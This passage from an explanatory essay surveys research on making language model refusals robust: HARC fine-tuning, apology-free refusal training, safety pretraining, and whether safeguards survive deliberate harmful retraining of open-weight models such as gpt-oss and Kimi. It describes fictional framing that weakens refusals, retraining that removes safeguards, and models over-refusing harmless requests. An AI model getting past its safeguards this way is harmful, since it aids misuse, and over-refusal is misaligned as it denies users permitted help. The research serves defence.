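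### Connecting recognition to refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues found that a fictional frame leaves most of a model's harm signal intact but weakens the refusal that should follow. The fine-tuning method in *HARC* is meant to make that signal lead to refusal more reliably.

The method builds on a finding in Llama 3.1 8B. A persona suppressed the model's refusal signal at first, but the signal came back once the harmful answer was under way, alongside a strong harm signal. The model kept answering, apparently detecting the harm in its own output without acting on it.

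An older method also trains models to recover after they begin a harmful answer. In 2024, the researchers who found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response also trained Llama 2 on examples that begin with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. A model trained this way might start to explain a tax evasion scheme, then stop and decline to continue. Llama 2 became much better at abandoning harmful answers, though harmful fine-tuning could still weaken its refusals.

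*HARC* works on the internal signals as well as the words. For each harmful request, the training program measures how closely the model's states point along the harm direction ($p_{\text{harm}}$) and the refusal direction ($p_{\text{refusal}}$), on a scale from −1 to 1. It then tries to make this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

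The target $m$ is 0.5. Suppose a request inside a story gives a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is zero because the harm signal is above the target. The second is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so training pushes up the refusal signal. On harmless requests, training pushes both signals down to zero or below. The program applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and another penalty keeps the model's replies to harmless requests close to the original ones.

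The harm score in the table averages results over four sets of prompts designed to get past refusals. It runs from 0, where every answer declines or redirects the request, to 1, where every answer fully complies. The other columns show how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
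|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

One of the four sets places requests in fictional scenes. On that set, the harm score fell from 0.245 to 0.010 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.637 to 0.010 in the smaller Qwen. This is good evidence that training can make a model less harmful under at least one kind of fictional framing.

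Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals did nearly as well on the fictional set, lowering both models' scores to 0.090. But it made them refuse 23.9% and 33.9% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. So the main advantage of *HARC* for fiction may be that the model will still write a harmless murder scene.

The method was weakest on prompts that disguised a request so thoroughly that the model barely detected any harm. The smaller Llama's score on these prompts fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The method strengthens the model's response to a signal of harm, so it does little when that signal is missing, but a story usually leaves the signal in place. The experiments did not include prompts written by someone who knows how the method works, which would be a harder test.

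### Explaining instead of apologising

Over-refusal is a particular problem for fiction, because stories often involve weapons, poison and fraud. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of over-refusal to the stock apologies in safety training data.

The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the example refusals were written. Some had an apology, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", some had an explanation of the harm, and some had both. In another version, the explanation named the action the user had asked about. The table gives the share of requests each model answered, and its harmful columns show results on two separate test sets.

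| Example refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless look-alikes | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless look-alikes | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then explanation | 40% | 2% and 2% | 52% | 1% and 0% |
| Apology only | 46% | 3% and 2% | 55% | 5% and 1% |
| Explanation only | 65% | 2% and 6% | 76% | 4% and 6% |
| Explanation naming the action | 75% | 4% and 5% | 84% | 6% and 8% |

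A model trained on apologies followed by explanations refused to say how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on explanations alone gave instructions for the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house. Kim and Kim suggest that training on stock apologies teaches the model to react to alarming words, whereas training on explanations teaches it to consider what the user wants. Moving the apology to the end of each training example also helped, raising the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 40% to 56%.

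Harmful compliance also rose slightly, by at most eight percentage points on either test set. On four tougher collections of harmful requests, Llama complied with 20% after training on explanations alone and 21% after training on apologies with explanations. Dropping the apology therefore made the model more useful without making it noticeably harder or easier to manipulate. This would help a novelist, but it wouldn't by itself stop someone from using a story to get real instructions. The main tests also didn't include retraining the models on new data.

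### Starting with the base model

*Safety Pretraining* changes the web text a model learns from, whereas the methods so far change a model that has already learned from ordinary web text. The researchers scored passages for harm, then had a language model rewrite risky ones with context about the dangers. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and used those conversations to write educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a special tag into harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the tag with such text.

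The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before further training, the ordinary base model gave unsafe completions to 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained model to 11%. Standard safety training then brought both close to zero, so a test at that point would have shown no benefit from safety pretraining.

The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. The ordinary model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only to about 8%. Mathematics data rarely weakened refusal in the larger models that Cao and colleagues studied, so these models may have been unusually fragile because they are small.

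The researchers also added the materials one at a time and measured harmful compliance after the same mathematics training:

| Text used to train the base model | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly worse. The researchers think that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The tags account for much of the remaining improvement, from 20.0% to about 8%. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal, because its introduction mentions a modest increase while its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

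In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise the tags because they appear at random points in a harmful passage, sometimes before the harm. Their method inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words, and an unsafe verdict ends the text. A model trained this way learns to check its own writing at regular intervals and stop if the text is unsafe. This approach resembles the 2024 method but starts much earlier.

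Li and colleagues' model learned to give safety verdicts during base training. When classifying answers, it caught 91% of unsafe ones, compared with 80% for a model that learned to give verdicts only after base training. Their model also gave less help with harmful requests when researchers manipulated the prompt or started the answer with agreeable words. These tests didn't use stories, but regular checks should suit a long scene that becomes dangerous only halfway through.

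### What survives deliberate retraining

Li and colleagues first tested retraining as it might happen on a hosted service, where customers supply the data but the provider controls the training. The provider mixed about 30 safety examples into each customer's data and made the model begin its answer with a safety check. After training on mathematics, the model gave harmful help in none of the tests. After training on harmful examples, it did so in 7%.

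Without those two controls, the figures rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. A provider could easily preserve the safe behavior the model learned in early training, but an owner who didn't want it could remove it. When someone runs a model locally, no provider is there to add the safety examples or require the check.

The table compares how several methods performed after researchers trained the models on harmful examples. The two sources used different models and tests, so the rows show broad outcomes rather than an exact ranking.

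| Method | Source | After harmful retraining | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking harm and refusal | *HARC* | Protection gone after about 160 examples | Little over-refusal |
| Redirecting internal states on harmful requests | *HARC* | Partial protection up to about 400 examples | Little over-refusal |
| Changing internal states across most of the network | *HARC* | Still refused | Refused 87.8% of harmless look-alikes |
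| Safety pretraining | Li and colleagues | More than 75% harmful compliance | Must rewrite the base model's training text |
| Regular safety checks, with provider's controls | Li and colleagues | 7% harmful compliance | Provider must control tuning and use |
| Regular safety checks, without them | Li and colleagues | 79.5% harmful compliance | Must add checks to the base model's training text |

The *HARC* results suggest a trade-off between keeping a model useful and making its safety training last. The method changes a small part of the model's internal states, which helps preserve its other abilities and keeps over-refusal low. But such a small change is also easy to reverse, and it lasted no longer than ordinary refusal training. Methods that changed more of the network lasted longer, but with the one that held throughout, the model nearly stopped answering harmless requests too.

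The result for safety pretraining is more surprising, because the same kind of model had held up well after mathematics training. It failed after training on harmful examples, even though Li and colleagues mixed in about 30 of its original tuning examples. Harmful compliance stayed above 60% even when the model used its own method of generating text, which steers away from words likely to lead to the harm tag. So safety pretraining can keep the accountancy firm from removing its model's safeguards by accident, but it doesn't stop a determined person from removing them from a public model.

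The remedies described earlier could help a careful developer, but someone who wants an uncensored model can leave them out. Limiting a model's movement along the Assistant Axis reduces harmful role-play only while the software running the model applies the limit. The penalty that protects refusals during role-play tuning works only if the person doing the tuning includes it.

Further tuning can also remove refusals from much larger models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B before its release to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Its refusals fell to nearly zero with no significant loss of general ability. OpenAI had expected this, because earlier research had shown that people can remove refusals from open-weight models, so it had planned from the start to measure what the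 model could do once it stopped refusing.

### Removing what the model knows

Tests by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge is harder to restore than its willingness to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the base model's training text as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. A model that complies with every request still can't explain a method it never learned and can't work out, so this safeguard should also hold when the request is framed as fiction.

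The main difficulty is that a model can work out harmful information that was removed from its training data. Li and colleagues studied this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, using a very small model. They counted a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, because patients and doctors need to know about side effects, but counted an answer to someone who wanted to cause heart failure as harmful. They removed every text that led from a harmful effect back to a drug, but the model could often reverse what it had learned from the harmless statements. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it answered 43.2% of the harmful questions.

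Removing all mention of harmful effects brought this figure close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Regular safety checks did better, with 2.2% harmful compliance and 75.0% accuracy, although that test used only harmless retraining. The invented world makes filtering look especially difficult because each harmful answer is a harmless fact reversed. Building real weapons requires many pieces of knowledge, some of which have few innocent uses. Tax evasion is closer to the invented world, because a model that knows how inspectors find hidden income can probably suggest ways to hide it.

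Removing only part of the training data on a subject may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the training text for hazardous material and also roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data therefore had no clear effect, but the comparison did not test removing a subject completely.

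The retrained, worst-case version of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's tests of biology and hacking. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained version outscored human experts on those questions but remained well below them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored roughly the same as o3 on external tests of biology knowledge.

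Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little to the danger from open-weight models already available. They hadn't retrained the rival models as they had gpt-oss, so they may have underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison was reasonable in August 2025, but open-weight models have since become far more capable, and the result gives no reassurance about the newer ones.

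A more recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. British and American government institutes found that the safeguards of its predecessor, Kimi K3, didn't block work on cyber attacks and that the model helped "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot removed material about cyber attacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

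Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Cutting material from this later training could not remove what K3 already knew. General programming practice probably supplied much of the rest of the model's ability to attack software, because finding a flaw to fix takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

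The cut doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary programming much. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot would need to compare the released and uncut versions on the same test to show that there was no loss. Training the missing material back into the downloaded weights might recover the lost 9.5 points, but the model already solves 81% of the hacking tasks without it.
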